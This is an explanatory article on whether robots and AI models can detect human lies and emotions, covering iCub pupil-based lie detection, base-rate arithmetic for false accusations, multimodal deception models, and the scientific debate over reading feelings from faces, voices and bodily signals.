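Nearly half the descriptions in the second round were lies. To see how iCub would do with fewer, one first needs its false-alarm rate, which here means the share of true statements that it labels as lies. The paper doesn't give this rate, but it follows approximately from the other figures. The calculation below imagines 1,000 statements, of which 45% are lies:

- Lies: 450. True statements: 550.
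- Lies caught: 0.57 × 450 ≈ 257
- All accusations: 257 / 0.736 ≈ 349
- False accusations: 349 − 257 = 92
- False-alarm rate: 92 / 550 ≈ 17%

Now suppose that only 5% of the 1,000 statements are lies and that the robot makes errors at the same rates:

- Lies: 50. True statements: 950.
- Lies caught: 0.57 × 50 ≈ 29
- False accusations: 0.17 × 950 ≈ 162
- Share of accusations that are right: 29 / (29 + 162) ≈ 15%

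About 85% of the robot's accusations would therefore be wrong, for the same reason that most of the people refused at the medicine cabinet would be honest. Its overall accuracy would rise to about 82%, because it recognises true statements better than lies and a larger share of the statements are now true. If a robot believed everyone, it would be right 95% of the time but catch no lies. This makes accuracy a poor way to compare lie detectors when lies are rare.

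A statement that the robot called a lie because of pupil readings would still have about a 15% chance of being one, compared with 5% for any statement. That might justify asking another question or checking the pillbox. But someone who made 20 true statements to the robot in a day could expect about three false accusations, which can do harm when repeated.

### The robot detective

*Can a Robot Catch You Lying?* (Gonzalez-Billandon, Aroyo and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment that used a wider range of behaviour. Participants watched videos of robberies and answered questions from iCub and from a human, each playing a detective. They had to tell the truth about one video. For the other, they had to imagine that the robber was a relative and lie to protect them. The researchers promised more money to those who played their roles well, and analysed data from 26 people.

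Liars behaved similarly with both detectives. They took longer to start answering than people who told the truth, and their pupils were wider. When a question invited a long answer, such as a description of the suspect's clothes, people who told the truth spoke for longer. The researchers trained software on these signs, the number of quick eye movements and the type of question, then tested it on people whose answers were not in the training data.

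The software was right about 69% of the new people's answers. It caught 82 of 100 lies, but labelled 44 of 100 true answers as lies. The researchers had tuned it this way because they thought it better to accuse someone and check afterwards than to miss a lie. Its accuracy fell to 63% on answers from an earlier pilot study with different questions.

When they trained it on some of a person's answers and tested it on other answers from the same person, accuracy rose to 73% and false alarms fell. The table shows how each version would perform if 5% of statements were lies. The last column is calculated from the published results and assumes the error rates stay the same.

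| Test | Lies caught | True statements labelled as lies | Accusations that would be right if 5% of statements were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCub card game, second round | 57% | about 17% | about 15% |
| Robot detective, new people | 82% | 44% | about 9% |
| Robot detective, pilot study | 68% | 42% | about 8% |
| Robot detective, people it had trained on | 71% | 24% | about 13% |

The version that caught the most lies made nearly the least reliable accusations, because it also labelled the most true statements as lies.

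This system also depended on human help. Participants wore an eye tracker, and the researchers measured the timing of answers by hand. They tried automatic speech detection too, but it sometimes registered the sounds people made before answering as the answer itself.

### Learning one person's habits

The researchers in both iCub projects argue that a robot can do better by getting to know each person. People's pupils differ, and so do their habits when they lie. In a care home, a robot would meet the same residents for months or years, so it could compare each resident's behaviour with how that person behaved in the past.

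The card game gives some support for this. Many players' pupils were narrower in the second round, perhaps because the players had relaxed, so iCub mistook some of their lies for truth. The researchers reran the game on a computer with a robot that averaged each of its two comparison values with the new reading after every card. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 76.7%, and recall from 57% to 73.7%.

In the earlier illustration, the two values were 0.10 and 0.40 mm, so the dividing line between truth and lie was 0.25 mm. If the next reading is 0.15 mm, the values become 0.125 and 0.275 mm, and the line drops to 0.20 mm. A reading of 0.22 mm then counts as a lie, though it would have counted as true before.

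This helps when a player relaxes, but it also brings the two values closer together with every card. The robot ends up judging whether a reading is wide compared with the player's recent ones, which works reasonably well when people lie about half the time. But someone who always tells the truth will still have some readings wider than their recent average, so this robot could repeatedly accuse them of lying.

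The best version reached 78.7% accuracy, with 76% precision and 80% recall. The researchers found it by trying many combinations of settings on the same 34 players, so it would probably do somewhat worse with new players.

To test whether software could judge new people, they also trained it on 25 players and tested it on the other nine. It used changes in pupil width from a baseline measured in the five seconds before each card. Precision and recall were both 71.1%. This is encouraging for robots meeting someone for the first time, but nine people are too few to show how well the software would work across ages, eye conditions and medicines that affect the pupil.

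To learn a person's habits, a robot also needs statements it knows are true or false. iCub got these by instructing players to lie and letting them show their cards. A home robot can rarely check statements so easily, and few families would want to practise lying to one. The researchers also tried a version that learned only from true descriptions and treated anything unusual as a lie. It caught 77.8% of lies, but only 60% of its accusations were right. At home, such a robot might mistake the effects of a new illness or a bad night's sleep for lying.

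Vidullan Surendran and Alan Wagner tested whether a robot could learn each person's "tells", the habits that give away a bluff in poker. In the game that Surendran and Wagner, in *Your Robot is Watching*, describe, a player puts down a card and names its suit, and the opponent decides whether to believe it. The robot watches for gestures such as touching the head or looking to one side. After each round it learns whether the player lied, and it uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely a lie is when it sees those gestures again:

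P(lie | gestures) = P(gestures | lie) × P(lie) / P(gestures)

Suppose a player has lied in 10 of 20 rounds, and touched their head in four of those rounds and one of the other 10. The next time they touch their head, the estimated chance that they are lying is 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 0.8.

In simulation, the method was right 95% of the time. But each simulated player made the same sequence of gestures with every lie, so the robot only had to discover that sequence. When the researchers changed it halfway through a game, the robot found the new one in only two of ten games.

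They then recorded ten people playing 466 rounds against a computer, a person and a robot. The method's accuracy fell to 53%, the same as the average for two human coders who watched the videos and learned the answer after every round. The method's accuracy ranged from 38% for one player to 64% for another. It was highest, at 58%, when people played against the robot, perhaps because they moved and expressed themselves more.

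Even recognising the gestures was difficult. The robot's software couldn't separate gestures that happened together or in quick succession, so the two coders had to list them by hand. Their lists often differed, and a robot can't reliably learn a person's tells if observers disagree about what the person did. The researchers scored agreement by counting the changes needed to turn one list into the other. If one coder lists five gestures and the other four, and it takes three changes to match them, agreement is (5 − 3) / 5 = 0.4. The average was 0.41.

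### People and polygraphs

People are poor at detecting lies, so a robot has a low standard to beat. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) cites research that puts human accuracy at about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Gonzalez-Billandon and colleagues cite a figure of 65% for experienced police officers, who relied more on their own experience than on known signs of lying.

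According to *Promises and lies*, a study of deception in written messages, people are bad at detecting lies mainly because they don't know what to look for. The study also notes that many psychology experiments don't reward participants for doing well, so it is hard to know how hard the liars were trying to be convincing. Manson and colleagues found another source of error. When students guessed how a partner had treated them, 87% of their guesses matched how they had just treated that partner. They may have assumed that others were like themselves, or wanted to justify their own choices.

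The polygraph, the best-known lie detector, records signs of bodily arousal such as sweating, breathing and blood pressure during an interview. Gonzalez-Billandon and colleagues cite accuracies of 81% to 91%, but note that the polygraph needs an experienced interviewer to ask the questions and interpret the results, and that trained people can often beat it. An honest person who is afraid of being disbelieved may also show arousal.

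Here too, many honest people would be wrongly accused if lies were rare. If 5% of the people tested were lying, and a polygraph correctly classified 90% of liars and 90% of honest people, only about 32% of those flagged as liars would be lying. A home robot would also lack the polygraph's controlled interview, in which the examiner chooses the questions and the person sits still.

### Models that watch and listen

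Newer systems use multimodal models, AI models that can process several kinds of input, such as video, sound and text. A robot with such a model would need only a camera and a microphone to process a person's words as well as their face and voice.

Miah and colleagues tested several of these models on two collections of videos. In one, people followed instructions to lie or tell the truth when describing someone they liked or disliked. Half the videos were lies. Models that received no training examples scored between 49% and 53%, about what guessing would give.

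The same models did better on recordings from real trials, where they scored between 51% and 67%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reached almost 80% from transcripts when the researchers gave it some labelled examples. But the labels in this collection were based largely on verdicts, with a guilty verdict meaning that the statement was labelled a lie, so a wrongly convicted person who told the truth would count as a liar. The scores therefore partly measure how well a model predicts the court's verdict.

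Words revealed the instructed lies more reliably than faces did. A language model trained on transcripts was right 68% of the time, while two systems trained on video alone scored 54% and 55%. Combining video and sound with the transcripts made both of those systems less accurate than using the transcripts alone. This suggests that what a visitor says may be more useful to a robot than how they look while saying it.

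Specialised training helps to some extent. In *DeceptionX*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list suspicious behaviour, reason about it and then give a verdict. They compared it with general models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

| Accuracy | Game show | Laboratory lies | Descriptions of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | 53% | 52% |
| DeceptionX | 70% | 61% | 61% |
| DeceptionX, tested on a collection it had not trained on | 58% | 56% | 56% |

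The last row is the most relevant to a home robot, which would meet new people in new situations. Accuracy in that row averaged 57%. Always answering "lie" would score about 54% on the full game-show collection and 50% on the other two. If the model were equally accurate on lies and true statements, and 5% of statements were lies, only about 6.5% of its accusations would be right, compared with 5% if it accused people at random. More capable models may do better, but researchers would have to test them on people and settings that were not in their training data.

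DeceptionX also explains its verdicts, which Zhang and colleagues consider essential where the stakes are high. An explanation might mention a shift in gaze or a trembling voice, which an investigator could check in the video. Its descriptions of people's behaviour matched the reference notes well, scoring about 79 out of 100, but only 61% of its verdicts were right. The model can therefore describe someone's behaviour accurately and still misjudge whether they are lying.

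## What do a person's face and voice reveal about what they feel?

An emotion recogniser has an easier task than a lie detector, because it only has to identify a feeling, not the motive behind it. Existing software can often match observers' judgments of the emotion in a face or voice, but it is much worse at matching what people report feeling. Psychologists disagree about how much a face could ever show.

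### How software learns to recognise emotion

Developers usually start with thousands of photographs or recordings that people have labelled. The Real-world Affective Faces Database, for example, contains almost 30,000 pictures from the internet, which 40 people labelled with emotions such as anger and surprise. A recogniser that its developers had tested on these pictures was the one that van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, used in a driving simulator. It processes each frame of a video as follows:

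1. Software finds the face and marks the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth.
2. It turns and crops the picture so that these points fall in standard places, and shrinks it to 112 by 112 pixels.
3. A neural network gives a confidence score to each of seven labels: neutral, happy, sad, angry, disgusted, surprised and afraid.

During training, an algorithm compares the network's scores with the label people chose and adjusts the network to bring the two closer. After training on many thousands of pictures, the network can label new faces.

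Voice recognisers learn similarly, but many predict valence and arousal instead of a named emotion. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on a collection of 237 hours of podcast conversation from 2,172 speakers. Listeners had rated each short segment for valence (how pleasant it sounded) and arousal (how excited it sounded). One of the models processed the sound and two others processed transcripts, because tone of voice is a better guide to arousal, and words to valence.

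Some collections of emotional expressions use actors. In one, 91 actors played anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or a neutral state. A developer can label each performance with the emotion the actor was playing, without needing observers to judge it, but an actor playing fear may not be afraid.

Another kind of software lists muscle movements without naming an emotion. It copies the Facial Action Coding System, in which trained people record movements by number, such as 4 for lowering the brow. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that such programs agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed pictures taken from the front. In a 2017 contest with a million everyday images, their accuracy dropped below 83%. Newer programs are probably better, but even a perfect list of movements would not establish what the person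 felt.

### What the accuracy figures measure

A version of the simulator's recogniser, trained on one collection of faces, matched people's labels for 75.6% of the faces in another. That is a good result on unfamiliar pictures, but it measures agreement with the labellers, and nobody had asked the people in the photographs how they felt. Barrett and colleagues point out that scientists often call this kind of agreement "accuracy", although it shows only that observers share an opinion.

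Suppose people label 100 photographs "angry", but 30 of them show people who were only concentrating. A recogniser that reproduced every label would score 100% while being right about anger in only 70 cases. More photographs labelled the same way would not correct this, because the mistake is in the labels.

Experiments can also make people seem more certain about emotions than they are. Many offer a short list of emotion words, so participants can reach the expected answer by elimination. In one experiment, a restricted list led people to agree that a frowning face showed fear. People agree much less often when they use their own words.

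A recogniser that scores well on one collection can also fail elsewhere. Van Elburg's team tried a second recogniser whose developers had reported excellent results. It labelled every face in the simulator neutral, and did the same when the researchers pulled exaggerated faces at a webcam.

Labels of felt emotion are scarce because somebody has to ask each person at the time what they feel. El-Tawil and her colleagues knew of only two audio collections in which speakers had rated their own valence and arousal. The field's history may also have contributed. *From seeing to showing*, a review of research on how people produce expressions, suggests that the long dominance of one theory helped to focus research on how people perceive expressions.

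### Does a scowl mean anger?

Basic emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous, holds that certain emotions, such as anger and fear, each have a typical facial expression that people everywhere share. People's expressions may differ from the typical one because they are hiding or exaggerating a feeling, often following the customs of their culture. Other psychologists think this variation is normal, and that people move their faces to suit the situation.

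Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, and four co-authors examined whether the evidence justifies inferring an emotion from a face. They reviewed more than 1,000 published findings and assessed the evidence for reliability, specificity, generalisability and validity.

A facial expression is a reliable sign of a feeling if people usually make it when they have that feeling. Barrett and colleagues count a rate of 70% or more as strong evidence of reliability, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak, using thresholds that basic-emotion researchers had helped to set. People scowl in about 25% of angry episodes, according to Barrett in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. The rest of the time they might cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. Happiness can be just as hard to see. In two studies of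 judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 gave a "Duchenne" smile, which also wrinkles the corners of the eyes and which many people take as a sign of real joy. Whether a fighter was interacting with the audience predicted these smiles better than how happy the fighter felt.

Specificity means that people rarely make the face without having the feeling. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. Most studies don't report how often this happens, which is a serious gap, because a robot sees the scowl and has to work backwards to the feeling. Imagine 1,000 moments in a home, in 40 of which somebody is angry. If people scowl in a quarter of the angry moments and in 5% of the others, the robot will see:

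- Angry scowls: 0.25 × 40 = 10
- Other scowls: 0.05 × 960 = 48
- Share of scowls that show anger: 10 / (10 + 48) ≈ 17%

The 25% comes from research. The other figures are invented, but they show how a face that is fairly typical of anger can still be a poor sign of it, for the same reason that most of the people a lie detector flags can be telling the truth.

Generalisability means the pattern holds in other groups of people and outside the laboratory. The wide-eyed, gasping face that Western textbooks call fear looks threatening to Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea. At the time of their review, Barrett and colleagues found no study measuring how people in small, remote societies spontaneously move their faces during emotional events. There was more evidence on posed faces, but people's poses match the textbook expressions better than their spontaneous movements do. A recogniser trained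 on posed faces may therefore learn what people believe an angry face looks like.

Validity is the hardest to establish because it requires independent evidence that the person has the feeling. No bodily measurement identifies anger or fear by itself, so researchers mostly rely on what people say they feel. Some people are unaware of a feeling or can't put it into words, but self-reports are still the best available check on a robot that is supposed to detect what people feel.

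### Professional actors

One objection to experiments with posed faces is that they give participants little context. A participant might hear only "You have been insulted, and you are very angry about it" and then pull a stock face. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) analysed 604 photographs by Howard Schatz, who had given well-known performers detailed scenes to act. In one scene, a biker leaves a bar just as a Porsche backs into his motorcycle.

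They asked 839 people to read the scenes without the pictures and rate how strongly each evoked 13 emotions. Three experts separately recorded every visible muscle movement in the actors' faces. To compare two faces, the researchers calculated a match score:

m = 2 × (movements the faces share) / (total movements in both faces)

If one face shows four movements, another shows six, and they share two, the score is 2 × 2 / (4 + 6) = 0.4. The score is 1 when all the movements match and 0 when none do.

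Of the 13 emotions, actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with the expected facial expression at even moderate reliability and specificity. Anger was not one of these, though it was the most common emotion, appearing in 128 scenes.

The researchers also let software group the scenes by their emotional content, without telling it which emotions to look for. It produced 80 groups, and in 34 of them the faces matched each other at least moderately well. Only one of these 34 groups had faces that resembled the textbook face for a single emotion, fear. In another, the actors raised their cheeks, tightened their eyelids and pulled up the corners of their mouths, as happy people are expected to. But the scenes in that group evoked interest, pride and surprise as well as happiness.

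Actors are experts at making feelings visible, so they may produce clearer signals than a visitor at a medicine cabinet. But a good actor may avoid the obvious expression, and a still photograph leaves out movement and voice. Barrett was also one of the researchers, so the study is not an independent check on her review. It is better evidence that people can convincingly show anger in many ways than that they do so at home.

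### What basic-emotion researchers reply

Both sides accept the results at the centre of the argument, but researchers who defend the link between faces and feelings think that critics judge them by the wrong standard. The results come from *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), which combined studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The average co-occurrence of each emotion with its full expected expression was 0.13, where 1 would mean that the expression appeared every time. Counting partial expressions raised this to 0.23. The correlation between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly they showed it was 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that these emotions do not reliably appear with their predicted faces.

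A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), reaches the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It reports that the link is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the combined effects reported across personality and social psychology. It also says that Durán and Fernández-Dols left out some relevant studies, including ones that compared the same person at different times, and that adding them would make the link stronger.

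Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings influence faces, but it accounts for only 9% of the variation between people (0.30² = 0.09). If feelings and expressions both follow a bell-shaped curve, someone who shows more fear than average has about a 60% chance of also feeling more fear than average, compared with 50% by chance. A link of that size can support a psychological theory, but it is too weak to justify a robot refusing someone medicine.

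Other researchers reply that the critics have looked at too little of the body. *What Basic Emotion Theory Really Says* (2019) argues that two of them attacked an outdated version of the theory and focused narrowly on faces for six emotions. In a commentary published alongside Barrett's review, Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and two colleagues proposed studying faces together with voices, head movements and posture. Someone who smiles while looking down and turning away may be embarrassed, for example, even though the smile may look like happiness in a photograph.

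Cowen and his colleagues also looked for patterns outside the laboratory. Bownds (2020) reports in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* that they applied machine learning to recordings of real-life behaviour to find out which expressions go with which social situations. They found that 16 expressions occur in similar situations around the world. This is important evidence against the idea that expressions vary without any pattern. It doesn't show what each person felt, because people in the same situation can feel differently. At a wedding, for example, nearly all the guests may smile, including one who is unhappy about the marriage.

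The two camps now agree on more than they appear to. Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance. Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who defend basic emotion theory, wrote in 2017 that no set of facial movements corresponds one-to-one with an emotion. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, they also accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a review of both positions, concludes that each side is right to reject the view it attributes to the other.

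Researchers still disagree about whether each emotion has a typical facial expression that people vary from, or no standard expression at all. Either way, a robot that treats a single expression as proof of a feeling will often be wrong.

### A frightening drive and a calm face

The driving-simulator experiment tested whether a recogniser can detect fear in people who have a reason to feel it. Van Elburg and his colleagues put 32 people on a moving platform that copied the motion of a real car. They rode as passengers in a "self-driving" car that went round a bend and stopped at a sign, sometimes with a pedestrian crossing. The car drove either calmly or more aggressively, braking later. Participants used a knob to rate their comfort continuously, from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable).

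The knob readings showed that aggressive driving made people uncomfortable, as intended, and that the pedestrian roughly doubled this effect. With calm driving, the pedestrian made no significant difference.

The researchers then ran the face recogniser on the most uncomfortable ride, the aggressive one with a pedestrian. They could analyse 24 people:

- Fifteen showed no detectable facial reaction, and the software labelled them neutral throughout.
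- Of the other nine, eight showed a "happy" expression, usually after the pedestrian had crossed.
- Four of the nine showed surprise.
- Fear was never the dominant expression. It received 0.19% of the software's total confidence, less than any other label.

The recogniser was known to confuse fear with sadness or surprise, so the researchers watched the videos themselves. They found no visible reactions that the recogniser had missed. Most people's faces did not show their discomfort, so a better recogniser would have made little difference.

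The "happy" faces may have shown relief. They may also have had little to do with feeling, since people smile for social reasons and sometimes when they are uncomfortable. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* argues that no single study shows even Duchenne smiles to be purely a sign of felt happiness. A robot that treated these smiles as signs of happiness would conclude that its passengers had enjoyed the ride.

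The experiment had some weaknesses. People knew they were in a simulator and could not get hurt, and many reacted less the second time. The room was dark, the webcam was above the screen, and some participants wore large eye-tracking glasses. But two earlier studies that van Elburg's team describes had similar results. In one, software labelled 94.3% of about 31,000 pictures of passengers neutral, 4.4% happy, and none afraid.

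The researchers left some people out of the analysis because the software could not reliably read their expressions, for reasons that included glasses, a lowered head and skin tone. A home robot can't exclude these people, and it would be unfair to them if it failed more often with them than with others.

The team had more success without facial data. They trained a second model to predict the position of the comfort knob from the car's motion and the person's skin conductance. Skin conductance is how well the skin carries a small current, and it rises with sweating. The table shows the model's results on data it had not trained on. A prediction counted as correct if it was within one point of the knob's actual position in the middle of the scale, or within two points at the ends.

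| What the model used | Average error (points out of 10) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Car's motion | 1.33 | 62.9% |
| Skin conductance | 1.66 | 55.5% |
| Both | 1.35 | 65.1% |

The researchers also tested the model on 14 people, each time training it on all the other participants. With both inputs, its predictions rose and fell with the reported comfort of all 14. It did about as well with the car's motion alone. This is partly because every participant had the same few rides, so the model could learn which moments were unpleasant. It might do worse on a new road.

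Even so, knowing what was happening to people was a better guide to their comfort than looking at their faces. A home robot might likewise learn more from a smoke alarm or a person lying on the floor than from anyone's expression.

Faces do sometimes reveal what people feel. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, people watched emotional videos while software scored their faces. The scores for positive expressions strongly tracked how much joy people reported, but the scores for negative expressions did not track reported sadness at all, which is a problem for a robot that is supposed to notice when somebody is unhappy. Some scientists avoid this problem by using such software only to measure expressions. For example, *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* reports how expressions spread between people on a call, and states that the software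 was not used to infer what anyone felt.

### Asking the speakers themselves

El-Tawil and her colleagues carried out a similar test on voices. They took models trained on listeners' ratings and checked them against ratings by the speakers. Their measure of agreement was the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC:

CCC = 2r × s<sub>1</sub> × s<sub>2</sub> / (s<sub>1</sub>² + s<sub>2</sub>² + d²)

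Here r is the ordinary correlation between the predictions and the speakers' ratings, s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> are the standard deviations of the two sets (how widely each is spread), and d is the difference between their averages. A CCC of 1 means that every prediction is exactly right, and 0 means no agreement. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the CCC falls if the predictions are consistently too high or too low. Suppose a model rates every speaker exactly 2 points too high. Then r is 1 and both sets have the same standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 2, the CCC is 8 / (4 + 4 + 4), or about 0.67.

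The more natural of the two collections contains 273 monologues, each about two minutes long. Speakers rated their own valence and arousal straight after talking. The table compares these ratings with estimates from two of the models and from the people who listened to the recordings.

| | Arousal (CCC) | Valence (CCC) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model against listeners' ratings | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Sound model against speakers' own ratings | 0.03 | 0.26 |
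| Transcript model against listeners' ratings | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Transcript model against speakers' own ratings | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Listeners against speakers' own ratings | −0.18 | 0.35 |

The sound model had learned fairly well how excited people sound to others, but this barely helped it predict how excited they felt. Predictions of valence were better but still modest.

The last row helps to explain why. For arousal, human listeners' ratings matched the speakers' own ratings even less closely than the models' predictions did, so a model that reproduced the listeners' ratings perfectly would still fail to predict how aroused the speakers felt. For valence, the listeners did slightly better than both models, but their agreement with the speakers was still modest. More podcasts rated by listeners would probably not help much, so developers would need recordings of people who had rated their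 own feelings.

In the second collection, actors performed conversations and later rated their feelings while watching the recordings. The sound model did much better, with a CCC of 0.53 for arousal and 0.42 for valence. But people who rate their feelings from a video are partly judging themselves as an observer would, and actors tend to make emotions obvious. A company that tested its robot only on such recordings could greatly overestimate how well it would work in a kitchen.

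The most encouraging result came from recordings in which people talked about something that mattered to them. The researchers had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, score each recording from 1 to 5 for its personal significance to the speaker, based partly on whether the speaker was describing something real or hypothetical. For the most significant recordings, the better models predicted valence with a CCC of about 0.6 to 0.8. At the two lowest levels, agreement on the monologues was close to zero.

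This suggests that a robot could sometimes tell whether a person feels good or bad, but only when the person is talking about something that matters to them. Its readings during small talk should be given much less weight. The finding needs confirmation, because the researchers checked only a tenth of the significance scores by hand and split just 273 monologues into five groups. It also applies only to valence, because arousal was too unpredictable to analyse this way.

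The successful models relied on words more than tone. On valence, the language models consistently beat the sound model at every level of significance. This is a limitation for a robot deciding whom to trust, since people can choose their words. The speakers in these recordings had no reason to hide their feelings. At the medicine cabinet, an honest visitor and a thief could tell the same story about chest pain, and a model that reads only the transcript would give them the same score.

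### Adding context

People rarely judge a face by itself, and a robot doesn't have to either. In a second part of the actors study, some participants saw only a photograph, while others also read the scene the actor was playing. Their judgments of the actor's emotion depended on the scene as well as the face. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, could also use context, such as an overturned chair or what someone has just said.

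Information about the person can also help. Seikavandi, Fimland and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling the Interplay of Eye-Tracking Temporal Dynamics and Personality for Emotion Detection*, recorded the eye movements of 73 people as they watched clips of actors. The researchers gave a model these recordings, along with each viewer's personality scores and the emotion the actor was playing. The model then predicted how viewers rated the actor's emotion and their own. Its best results, on a scale where 1 is perfect, were 0.77 for the emotion viewers saw in the actor and 0.58 for what they felt themselves.

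Knowing the actor's emotion helped most with the first task, and knowing the viewer's personality helped most with the second. A robot that has spent years with a family might therefore read them better than it reads strangers. But some people appeared in both the training and test data, so the model would probably do worse with anyone new.

General-purpose AI models have a similar weakness with hidden emotions, which a person implies without stating. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine language models on questions that experts wrote in Chinese and English. Some questions were about apparent emotions and others about hidden ones. All nine models did worse on the hidden emotions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of them.

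| | Apparent, Chinese | Hidden, Chinese | Apparent, English | Hidden, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% | 58% | 60% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 57% | 60% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 48% | 57% | 33% |

In one test question, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying what is wrong with it. The colleague answers, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most of the models answered that the colleague felt hurt, but the experts' answer was dislike or dissatisfaction. A robot that made this mistake might comfort someone who was annoyed with it. Several models also overreacted to single phrases. They rated a user's risk of a crisis too high when the user complained of stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday.

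These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test also used only text about invented people, so its correct answers are experts' opinions rather than what anyone felt. Testing whether vision-language models can recognize what people feel would require recordings of real people, shown with and without the surrounding context.

Context can also mislead a robot when it comes from the person the robot is judging. At the medicine cabinet, the visitor's frightened face fits their story about chest pain, so a model that combines the two may become more confident that the visitor is afraid for the woman, even though the robot still needs to check the story.

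## What do heart rate and skin conductance reveal?

People can choose their words and, to some extent, their expressions, but they can't decide to stop sweating. Some designers therefore prefer signals from the body, such as heart rate, skin conductance, breathing and skin temperature. These signals can show that a person's body has become more active, but they are much worse at showing which emotion the person feels, or whether emotion is the cause.

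### From nerves to a label

The autonomic nervous system controls functions such as heartbeat and sweating without conscious effort. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action, and its parasympathetic branch slows it down to save energy. *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults* links the sympathetic branch mainly to fear, anxiety and anger, and the parasympathetic branch to relief, contentment and sadness, although many emotions involve both.

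An emotion recogniser based on these signals works in four steps:

1. The visitor's nerves speed up the heart and activate the sweat glands.
2. A sensor records the change.
3. Software reduces each stretch of the recording, often 30 or 60 seconds, to a few numbers called features, such as the average heart rate.
4. A model trained on labelled recordings uses the features to choose a label, such as "stressed".

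Many things besides emotion affect the first two steps:

| Signal | How a robot could get it | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate and its variability | Chest electrodes, a watch or a camera | Exercise, posture, caffeine, fever, some medicines |
| Skin conductance | Electrodes on the wrist, fingers or palm | Heat, humidity, dry skin, a loose sensor |
| Breathing | A chest belt, or a camera or radar aimed at the chest | Talking, exercise, asthma |
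| Skin temperature | A sensor on the skin or a thermal camera | A cold room, hot water, fever |

Heart rate variability is how much the time between heartbeats changes. It usually falls under stress, when the heart beats faster and more regularly. A common measure is the root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD). Suppose four intervals between beats last 800, 840, 790 and 830 milliseconds. They average 815 milliseconds, which is a heart rate of about 74 beats a minute. The differences between neighbouring intervals are 40, −50 and 40, so:

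RMSSD = √((40² + 50² + 40²) / 3) ≈ 44 milliseconds

One missed beat would create a false interval of about 1,600 milliseconds and make the measured variability many times larger. Measuring variability therefore requires a cleaner signal than measuring heart rate does.

Skin conductance has a slowly changing level and short rises on top of it. *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection* (Liu and Ning, 2026) gives a typical level of 2 to 20 microsiemens. A short rise takes one to three seconds to peak and another two to ten to fall halfway back. If a robot asks a question just as a door slams, the responses to the two events can overlap. The sensor must touch the skin, so the robot would have to get the reading from something the person wears or holds.

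A camera can measure the pulse from a distance. Each heartbeat sends a little more blood into the face, which changes the colour of the light the skin reflects by an amount too small to see. Software averages the colour of the forehead and cheeks in every frame, then looks for a rhythm within the normal range of heart rates. Head movements, talking and flickering lamps can hide this rhythm or produce a similar one. Melanin absorbs light, so the signal from darker skin is weaker and errors tend to be larger, especially in dim rooms. A robot that judged people by their pulse could therefore misjudge those with dark skin more often.

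### Do emotions have bodily fingerprints?

Some psychologists think each emotion has its own pattern of bodily changes, which researchers call a fingerprint. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, tested this idea by combining about 200 laboratory studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness. In these studies, researchers tried to produce an emotion, for example with a film or a memory, and measured how the body changed. Siegel and colleagues put the changes on a common scale:

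d = (average during the emotion − average before it) / standard deviation

If heart rate rises from 70 to 75 beats a minute and its standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5.

Across the emotions, 59.4% of the bodily measures rose on average, so emotions clearly do affect the body. But the pattern of rises did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Results for the same emotion also differed a great deal between studies. To measure this, the researchers used a statistic called I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain:

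I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Here k is the number of results and Q measures how widely they spread around their average. If the results differed only by chance, Q would be about k − 1. With 11 results and a Q of 20, I² is (20 − 10) / 20, or 50%. In the meta-analysis, I² was at least 30% for 54% of the average effects. How the emotion was produced, such as with a film or an imagined scene, explained little of this variation.

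Siegel and colleagues think the variation is a normal part of emotion. An angry person may shout, cry or sit very still, and each makes different demands on the heart and lungs. The studies could not test this explanation directly, because few measured those demands or varied the situation in detail. The evidence was also uneven, with 244 results for heart rate and only six for skin temperature.

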